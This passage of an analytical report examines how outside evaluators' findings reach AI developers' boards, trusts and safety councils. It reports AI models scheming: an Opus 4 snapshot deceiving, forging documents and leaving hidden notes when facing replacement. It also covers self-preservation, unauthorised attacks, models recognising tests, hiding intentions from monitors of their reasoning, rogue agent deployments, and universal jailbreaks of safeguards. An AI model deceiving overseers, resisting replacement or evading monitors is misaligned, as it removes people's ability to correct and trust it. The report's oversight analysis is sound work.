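| Non-public material | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some data on the pace of research, material from the sabotage review |
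| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but the report didn't establish this |
| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | METR's objections fell from 23 to 12 | METR dropped 8 objections | METR dropped 2, expecting corrections |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Confidentiality check | Confidentiality check and a veto | Confidentiality check and a veto |

### The two sabotage reviews

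In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. The company wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and released it with an internal review and a review by METR.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained the models. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them, which would falsely reassure people who monitor its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the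 pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR also wanted to question employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether any employee had filed a whistleblowing report about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic said it had received no reports of RSP breaches related to sabotage. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.

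METR relied on Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective training compute from an earlier model to Opus 4 when judging what Opus 4 could do, but it could not directly verify them.

The next review was much faster. According to Anthropic's policy log (2026), the company published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, a day before METR officially began its review. METR sent a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published reviews of both versions. In its announcement, it recommended the review of the original report, so that readers could see what Anthropic had written before outsiders commented.

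In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepted the rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that directors wouldn't have when deciding whether to release a model.

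### Sixteen employees and a question about 50%

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under its rewritten RSP, has a section on automated research. The company fears that AI able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up a field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to give dangerous new technology to AI systems with harmful goals. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe very low because Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate the work fully.

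Anthropic's automated tests no longer did much to show this. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of AI research tasks. On another test, it scored 0.613. That test's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, so the test could no longer rule this out.

The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed this was more than 50% likely, which was the threshold.

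METR saw the questions employees were asked, and reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result whether all 16 employees believed the chance was 40% or one in a thousand.

At first, three of the employees said a replacement was likely and two said it was already possible, as METR had pointed out in its March review, citing the model's system card. Anthropic then directly messaged employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

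Four of the five then chose the lowest answer, but the fifth never directly did. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and included them among those who did not think the model met the threshold. METR considered this inaccurate. By its count, after the follow-up, 15 employees had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered the question directly.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people who gave worrying answers, so the follow-up was much more likely to make the model look less capable than more capable. The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction. Its title named the capability level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the table with the key question asked about abilities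 that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR classed these as minor problems, along with the small sample.

METR was more concerned about whether employees can answer such a question at all. It has run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the experience left it sceptical that people judge these effects well, especially for a model they have barely used. On a related question, how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, Anthropic's respondents gave estimates ranging from 30% to 700%.

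Anthropic can fairly reply that the survey's test was cautious. Replacing one entry-level researcher falls far short of automating all of the company's research, so even 16 answers that the model could replace one would not have meant that a catastrophe was near. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research or come very close to it.

METR replied that danger could start well before full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even with people still choosing the direction of the research. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but said it lacked the expertise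 in biology and cybersecurity to check.

Anthropic's private material helped, but METR agreed with Anthropic's rating largely because of evidence that wasn't in the Risk Report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that, based only on the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

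This agreement covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 2026 risk report on that model, Anthropic promised to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers.

### Nine weeks with Anthropic's staff

The May review took nine weeks. Anthropic gave a small METR team the extra material on 6 March, and METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April METR delivered two finished versions, one for the Risk Report as it stood and one for use if Anthropic made certain corrections. METR published both on 8 May.

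The review took more than twice the 30 days that the RSP now asks external reviewers to take, and it came about ten weeks after the Risk Report was published. That was too late to influence the report's approval, though the review could improve the next report.

METR describes discussing the material with Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. Such a channel is useful for getting quick answers to technical questions, and through this one METR learned that the fifth employee had never directly answered. The staff who answered METR's questions also had the list of disagreements a month before the final review. They could have forwarded it to a director immediately, but METR doesn't say whether anyone did.

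Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of METR's March and May reviews, which METR attributes to the two still trying out the process. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and it redacted nothing from the May review. In March, METR reworded one minor objection that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic's training had changed between two models. METR mentions no veto for the October pilot, only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for confidential information and that METR's conclusions wouldn't be subject to its approval.

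All three reviews accept Anthropic's rating, but the company could have used its veto to block one that didn't. Doing so quietly would have been harder, because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was doing a review, and people would eventually have asked where it was. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact confidential information but not veto a whole review.

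### Did Anthropic correct the report?

METR expected Anthropic to clarify in the Risk Report that one employee had never directly put the chance below 50%. It also expected Anthropic to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Without that word, the report slightly overstated how much the survey had ruled out.

It is unclear whether Anthropic made either change. In its 8 May post announcing the review, METR said only that the revisions were expected. Anthropic's policy log has no entry about them up to 26 May, although it mainly records changes to the RSP and related documents. No corrected report seems to be public, but the company could have replaced the original without announcing it.

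One missing answer out of 16 would not have changed the risk rating. A director would have cared more that nearly a third of the employees had first said the model could probably replace a junior colleague, or already could. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card, but the Risk Report's summary of the survey gave only the final result. A director who read only the Risk Report would have thought the staff had agreed from the start.

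METR's broader criticism may have had more influence. In March it recommended replacing the survey of 16 people with more rigorous tests, and in May it wanted Anthropic to pay more attention to research speeding up before it is fully automated. The August 2026 Risk Report included a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic also reported signs that AI was accelerating its research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

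Anthropic had already written, when it followed up with the five employees, that it expected assessments like the survey to become much more ambiguous. It had its own reasons to look for something better, so METR deserves only part of the credit.

### What the board and the trust knew

In all three reviews, METR describes its dealings with Anthropic in some detail, down to comments in a shared document, but mentions no contact with a director or trustee. The trust gained its formal right to request a review on 29 April 2026, two days after METR delivered the finished May review, so it cannot have used that right to request any of the three.

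The trustees and directors may still have read METR's reviews, which were public. Anthropic also formalised regular briefings for the trust on the same day it granted the new right. An employee may also have sent them a draft, although the RSP's requirement to pass on feedback on a Risk Report covers only internal feedback. Neither body appears to have commented publicly on any of the reviews.

They may have seen nothing to respond to, because METR agreed with the overall rating each time. METR calls an objection "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR reject a report's main conclusion, and it did not use that label in any of the three. It came closest in May, when it wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of its objections critical if the answers had not been good enough. Nobody outside Anthropic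 knows whether a critical objection would have gone to the board or stayed in the Slack channel until the staff and METR had resolved it.

METR doesn't seem to have lost its access for criticising the February report. In summer 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning an independent review with METR as well as its own analysis. METR later got employee-like access to the company, and in November it reviewed the automated research section of the August report.

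Anthropic's staff also cite METR's results to support their conclusions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's testing had produced consistent findings. This summary may be accurate. But METR's findings on Opus 4.6 were also consistent with Anthropic's rating, and a director told only that would not have known that METR thought the company had failed to make its case.

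### Private reports to four companies

In May, METR also published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. Some of the report's evidence came from a separate exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated, in which a red team worked from inside the company.

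METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this in the following months.

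A board might find this kind of assessment more useful than a review of a single model, because METR assessed how each company controlled its internal AI, whether or not it planned to release anything. Model 2 appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model, according to Axios, but the company doesn't plan to release it. An oversight body that mainly reviews launches might never examine such a model.

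METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. None of the companies had the right to approve or block publication, which Anthropic had in the earlier reviews. METR sent them a draft a week in advance as a courtesy and made minor edits after hearing their comments.

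The companies kept considerable control in other ways. Any of them could leave the exercise without public notice before approving the disclosure of its information, so the public would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left. The companies could also have METR remove or anonymize non-public details, and METR pointed out a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions. The removals included some interesting supporting details.

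METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with them affected such choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

Because of these omissions, it matters who read the private reports. A director at Meta who saw only the public version might not know whether an anonymous example came from Meta or a competitor, and the private report was the natural place to check.

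In its published summary, METR refers to the recipients only as "participants", without naming any person, board or committee. It thanks staff at each company for their work on the process, so those staff probably received the private reports first. Anthropic's staff could have passed their report to the board or the trust, and OpenAI's could have passed theirs to the Safety and Security Committee. None of the four companies appears to have said whether its directors received a private report, and no response from any of their boards is publicly known.

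OpenAI's directors would have had particular reason to read theirs. The Hugging Face break-in came about two months after METR published its conclusions. METR had not predicted the break-in, which was not a lasting rogue deployment, but a director who had read in May that internal agents might be able to operate without permission could have asked how the company monitored them during tests and who had authority to stop a test when an alarm went off.

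## Google DeepMind's internal safety councils

Google was one of the four companies that received a private report from METR in 2026, but it would have been hard for an outsider to tell which body there should read it. The safety policy of Google DeepMind, the division that builds the Gemini models, used to name three councils, but the current version names none. Google says elsewhere that a forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases. There is no known public record of this forum or any of the councils receiving an outside evaluator's report, or delaying a release because of one.

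### An unnamed "governance function"

The policy is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google published version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, and it was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. For example, a model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

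Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One level covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight, to the point where Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. If a model switched off its own logging, as in the invented example, that would be evidence that it had reached this level.

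Google tests each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses a threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, "involving internal and external experts as needed", and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached a level, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. The release can go ahead only if the "appropriate governance function" then agrees.

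Google doesn't say in the framework whether this function is a committee, a department or a single manager. An earlier version apparently required approval from a "corporate governance body", according to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises company policies. That phrase now appears only in the rules for the framework's yearly review. Google also no longer specifies who reviews response plans, which was the job of the three councils. Under the February 2025 version, those plans could lead Google DeepMind to put a deployment on hold if it had no adequate safeguards ready.

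A GovAI staff member criticised the new governance section in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The one-paragraph section states that responsibilities are clearly allocated and that escalation procedures exist, but it doesn't specify who makes which decision, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree. In the same analysis, the staff member welcomed other changes, including the new lower tier and stronger protection against insiders who might steal a model.

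The names may be missing for an innocent reason. According to the analysis, the document now refers to "Google" instead of Google DeepMind, and Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't appear to have written a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union. A company drafting a text for regulators might prefer general terms that stay accurate after a reorganisation. But a tester now learns less from the framework about whom to contact than she would have in early 2025.

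The function has a lot of discretion. When it weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider that other companies already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, so Google's would add little danger. Anthropic requires separate approval from its board and trust for a decision that relies heavily on this argument, but Google's framework has no such requirement. The function can also let a small group of trusted testers use a model before Google has finished assessing its dangerous abilities.

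If a model reaches one of the levels for automated research or loss of control, Google needs the function's approval for public releases and for high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model build internal security systems or automate AI research. The internal uses need approval even if Google never planned to sell the model.

### What is public about each body

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) is more specific than the framework. It identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, so the forum is probably the "governance function" for most launches. It also describes an AGI Futures Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can.

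| Body | Known members | Known role | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Analysed risks from AGI and recommended safety measures | Named in earlier versions of the framework |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired in 2025 by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led work on responsibility | Checked research and projects against Google's AI principles | Still on Google's policy website in August 2026 |
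| Trust and Compliance Council | Not public | A Google body, not specific to DeepMind | Named in earlier versions of the framework |
| Launch Review forum | Not public | Approves model releases | Described in February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises the board and management on AGI | Described in February 2026 |

The Responsibility and Safety Council still existed after its removal from the framework, because Google credited it in August 2026 with helping to make its robotics models safe. In the 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google wrote that the council had reviewed the results of internal safety evaluations and made release decisions. By February 2026, Google was attributing those decisions to the Launch Review forum. The council may have handed over the job, or its members may sit on the forum.

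It is less clear what happened to the AGI Safety Council. The AGI Futures Council has a similar name but covers much broader subjects, including safety priorities, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. Google describes it as a complement to the launch reviews and gives no indication there that it replaced Legg's council.

All the known chairs are senior employees of Google DeepMind. They work under its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

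The AGI Futures Council is the only one of the five known to include directors. An evaluator who reached one of them would have taken her concern beyond Google DeepMind. Whether she had also taken it beyond management would depend on the director, since Pichai sits on Alphabet's board. But the council advises on long-term questions, and Google doesn't mention any power over a particular model. If she had eleven days before a launch, her best hope would be that the director raised the concern with the full board or called Pichai.

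### Taking a concern to another employee

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust, Google DeepMind's councils are not separate from management. A tester who persuaded Legg that a model was dangerous would have reached someone with great influence, but he would also be part of the management whose decision the tester was questioning.

Legg would also understand her evidence. He has worked on the dangers of AGI since before DeepMind existed, and he wouldn't need to ask staff what it means when a model recognises a test. OpenAI's part-time directors and Anthropic's trustees have less time for such questions, and most have less technical knowledge. An employee council can also call in the engineers the same afternoon and order another experiment.

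This works well as long as the council and the business want the same thing. But if Hassabis or Pichai has promised customers a model by a certain date and a council objects, Google hasn't published a rule that would stop either of them from overruling the council or changing its members. The council could appeal to Alphabet's directors, but they also oversee advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars, and no outside body like Anthropic's trust chose them for their concern about safety.

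Executive approval seems to be the normal arrangement at other large developers too. Meta's February 2025 framework let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or demand better safeguards. Microsoft's framework from the same month left the decision on its riskiest models to the executives in charge of AI governance, or to people they appointed, and made the process subject to internal audit and board oversight. Both companies may have changed their rules since. Executive approval is also the first step at OpenAI and Anthropic, but both have an additional body above the executives.

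### Who tests Gemini, and who reads the results

Google has used outside safety testers since the first Gemini models. In early 2024, several groups tested a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks. They could query it through a chat window or from their own programs, and could turn the safety filters down or off. They had black-box access, meaning they could see the model's answers but not its internal workings. The groups regularly presented their work to Google's internal teams, who advised them on what to examine next.

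For Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, outside groups devised their own methods, wrote their own reports, and gave Google their raw data, including prompts and the model's answers. Google's staff reviewed the data and rated the severity of each problem, taking into account how harmful it was and how often it occurred. A council was presumably more likely to see these ratings than the original reports. The ratings could also have been harsher than the testers' own, since Google knew more about how people would use the model.

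That release also caused a dispute about whether Google had told the public enough. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, a Google spokesperson replied without answering the question, although Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to be open about its safety evaluations unless this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit, and to give its home government any details it couldn't publish.

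PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of breaking this promise. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, points out that the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out external testing and that a later version mentioned outside testers without naming them. Without the names, a journalist could not ask the testers whether they had objected or whether anyone senior had listened.

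Google gave more information about Gemini 3, though not all in one place. Mowshowitz complained that the safety documents he read didn't name the outside testers. He argued that known organisations could at least confirm Google's basic facts on release day and say they weren't horrified, even if their full reports took longer. Google named some of the testers in the *Progress Report*. It had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others.

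The same document describes the Launch Review forum one page earlier, but Google doesn't connect the two passages. The forum might have read Apollo's full assessment, a paragraph about it, or nothing about it. The framework allows all three, because staff consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and no rule requires them to give the original reports to whoever approves the release.

Under the framework, if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, the company aims to share relevant information, including evaluation results, with the appropriate authorities. A government could then put pressure on Google's leaders. But Google's staff would first have to agree that the model had reached that level, which might be what they and an outside tester disagreed about.

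### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more than 90 pages long. It has a general section on independent external safety testing and about a page each on outside tests in three areas: weapons (such as biological and chemical ones), cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. A page is probably enough to report the main result, but weeks of testing produce far more evidence than that, and someone who had to approve the model would want to see the rest.

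The report treats loss of control differently. Its comparison of Argon with Google's thresholds for this risk has no separate section on independent testing, though outsiders' work may appear elsewhere. An outside opinion might be most useful to a council here, because Google's own researchers would be judging whether a model they had trained could evade them.

Google launched Argon in stages. Kavukcuoglu announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The next day, IBTimes UK reported that Google was first giving it only to selected partners and people who defend computer systems, and was holding back wider access until it had done more safety and performance tests (*Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks*, 2026). On 13 October, Google updated the model card and published a post on the model's safety and security, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon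 responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

This is the nearest thing to a safety delay in Google's recent releases. A council could have been behind it, but the product team could equally have planned a gradual launch months earlier. Giving defenders a head start makes sense for a model that is good at hacking, even if no one objected to a full release. The "performance" tests also suggest that Google had commercial reasons to wait. No publicly known fact connects the decision to a council or to an outside evaluator's finding.

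In other cases too, no council decision to delay or change a Gemini release seems to have become public. The framework wouldn't record one because it contains rules, not how Google has applied them. The *Progress Report* describes the testing of Gemini 3 and Google's conclusion that it was safe to deploy, but mentions no objections. A decision could still appear in the Argon safety report or in one of Google DeepMind's many published model cards, though Google could also have left it out of all these documents.

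OpenAI's case is a reason not to read too much into this. The public learned of its committee's two requests for delay only because the chair testified in a lawsuit. Nobody has questioned Legg, Ibrahim or King under oath about a Gemini launch, so they may have held back several models or none without the public knowing.

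## Findings that changed a model through staff

Outside evaluators have led developers to change models without any known help from a board, trust or council. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic changed the model's training before releasing it. The same year, OpenAI fixed weaknesses that American and British government testers had found in its products. In both cases the testers dealt with employees who agreed there was a problem and could act on it.

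### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to look for dangers that its own tests might have missed. Apollo tested a snapshot of the model saved partway through training, in situations where deceiving or sabotaging its developers would help it reach a goal. One situation included information that a successor was about to replace the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It also forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future versions of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but it schemed so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

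Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour in their own tests. They blamed most of it on the snapshot obeying system prompts too readily. System prompts are the instructions a business gives a model before a user types anything. Most of Apollo's tests used one that told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, and none used an ordinary one. Anthropic also pointed out that some details were artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic still called the increase in scheming since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning.

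While investigating the obedience problem, staff discovered that they had accidentally left a dataset out of the model's training. It was the only one at that stage of training that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it, but they didn't think the omission was the only cause and also made several other kinds of changes. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as older Claude models.

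The published evidence does not establish that Apollo's warning led to the retraining. Anthropic says only that it had not yet fixed the problem in the snapshot Apollo tested, so staff could have started on the fixes before Apollo reported anything.

Anthropic's later pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) gives some support for a causal link. In it, Anthropic explained that its evaluations of the model's alignment had influenced training "at a high level", affecting how much training against harmful behaviour the staff used and how far that training emphasised system prompts. Anthropic doesn't single out Apollo's tests, which may have made the staff take the problem more seriously or only confirmed a decision they had already made. An internal message that changed the training plan and cited Apollo's report would settle the question, but no such message is public.

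### Testing the final version

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Its staff had tried similar scenarios themselves and believed the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. A critic quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice, and then not hire it again for the final model. The critic thought companies that disclosed no such risks were far worse.

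Apollo tested the released version and published its comparison with the snapshot about four weeks after the launch. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) covers seven tasks, each in two settings. In the milder setting, Apollo gave the model a goal without stressing it, or, in one task, gave it no goal. The released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot in this setting. In the stronger setting, Apollo told the model that nothing mattered except its goal. The overall rate did not change significantly, as the released version schemed less on four tasks and more on three.

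The staff's prediction was therefore only partly right. Even in the milder setting, the released model schemed more than any of the Claude Sonnet models.

The results also raise a question about Anthropic's explanation, because the fixes helped least when the system prompt was most forceful. If excessive obedience to system prompts caused most of the scheming, one might expect the fixes to help most in those cases. The explanation could still be right. Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, but many of Apollo's goals, such as promoting renewable energy, were harmless in themselves, and the model may not have classified an order to pursue them as harmful.

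Apollo also had doubts about its own advice. When it gave the advice, it did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, what safeguards the company planned, or how it would classify the model's risk. Apollo later described the advice as a "soft recommendation" not to deploy the snapshot before further investigation and safety training, and said it was still unsure whether it had been too cautious. It also published the wording it wished it had used, which warned that ordinary users were likely to encounter deception and recommended that Anthropic find the cause and train the model further before deploying it.

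A director might have reacted very differently to the two wordings. The original reads like a recommendation against the release, while the revised one lists work for the training team. Anthropic's staff did much of that work.

### Who at Anthropic saw the advice

Apollo sent Anthropic a private report containing some details it didn't publish. Anthropic later gave METR the report for its first review of Anthropic's sabotage risk. No public record shows whether the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) read it.

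Anthropic compiled a capabilities report and shared it with the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust. The report collected the scores of every snapshot, so that a worrying result from earlier in training wouldn't be missed if the final model scored lower. But its purpose was to help decide which safeguards the model needed, based on the model's abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomous work. Anthropic published Apollo's findings in a separate assessment of the model's alignment. The capabilities report may have mentioned them too, but nothing in the system card indicates that it did.

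Anthropic also promised a nearly complete copy of the capabilities report to the British and American government institutes, which had tested the model before release. It made no such promise to Apollo in the system card.

The RSO, an employee who shared responsibility for the decision on safeguards, probably knew about the advice anyway. It is harder to guess what the directors and trustees knew. If someone told them, they may have had little to decide, because Anthropic was still training the model and nobody is known to have argued for releasing the snapshot.

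They could have asked about the other half of Apollo's advice, which concerned use inside the company. Anthropic says that employees and outsiders piloted its models before the launch, but doesn't specify which snapshots they used, so the public can't tell whether the company followed this part of the advice.

### Government testers and OpenAI's engineers

The link between finding and change is much clearer in two projects that OpenAI ran with government testers in 2025. One was with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In July, CAISI specialists examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security weaknesses. They at first thought attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses, but after more work found that they could, and immediately told OpenAI. OpenAI fixed them within one business day,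 according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI's team access to unreleased prototypes, to models with some of their usual restrictions removed, and to the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep working.

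The British team met OpenAI's staff about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and sometimes worked directly with the technical teams. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of the automated filters. OpenAI then gave the team the improved version to attack again. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

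These findings seem to have caused at least the individual repairs. OpenAI apparently hadn't known about the two weaknesses that CAISI reported, and it fixed them a day later. The general improvement in the biological safeguards is harder to attribute to the British institute alone, because OpenAI also drew on other testers in campaigns that took more than 5,000 hours.

OpenAI and NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, both attribute the security improvements to CAISI's evaluations. OpenAI has an interest in presenting such partnerships as a success, and NIST has an interest in showing that its testers are useful. Still, a false claim about a specific repair would be risky for OpenAI, because the people who found the weakness could contradict it.

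OpenAI doesn't mention its Safety and Security Committee or its Safety Advisory Group in its account of the two projects. The directors may have heard about the work in one of their regular briefings, but the engineers didn't need them to know about it to act on the findings.

### Government findings and releases in 2026

Government testers kept finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models in 2026, and OpenAI kept making repairs before and around launches. No known case shows that a government tester's finding delayed a release.

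In April the British institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. It found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to comply with every prohibited request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The method took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

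OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card described the safeguards as the company's strongest to date. This may well have been true, but the testers who had just broken an earlier version couldn't confirm it.

GPT-5.6 followed in July. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, according to Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks the testers reported and took measures against them. The institute expected more testing to find similar attacks.

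The British institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, this time to see whether the model would attack computer systems without permission. All the attacks were simulated, and the testers had turned off the filters that would normally block them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. A model can improve in general while getting worse in one respect, but a director would have had reason to ask about the difference.

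The institute published this finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. On the same day, CBS News reported that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The institute's finding was about the older model, though, and OpenAI's own tests had found the problems reported in the newer one.

Anthropic's latest delay is similar. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would hold back a new model for six weeks and limit employees' use of it. He wrote that the filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outside evaluators were working inside the company by then, and one of them might have found the problem,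 but Amodei presented the decision as Anthropic's own judgement.

### Why a repair is easier than a disputed release

Engineers can easily check a report like CAISI's. The tester sends the steps, and an engineer repeats them, changes the product and tries them again. If the attack no longer works, both sides can agree that the fault is gone, even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is. The engineer usually has the authority to make the change, and the company wants it made because a break-in would harm its customers. If CAISI had first taken the two weaknesses it found to a committee of part-time directors, users would probably have stayed exposed for longer than a day.

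A dispute over whether to release a model has no such test. The GPT-5.6 findings came close to raising such a dispute. OpenAI could address every attack on the institute's list and still have to decide whether to sell a model that testers had broken in every round and expected to break again. That decision depends on how much harm the undiscovered attacks could do, how quickly OpenAI would notice them, and how much risk is acceptable for the model's benefits. Engineers can help estimate the first two, but they normally can't cancel a launch, and the managers with that power have promised the product to customers.

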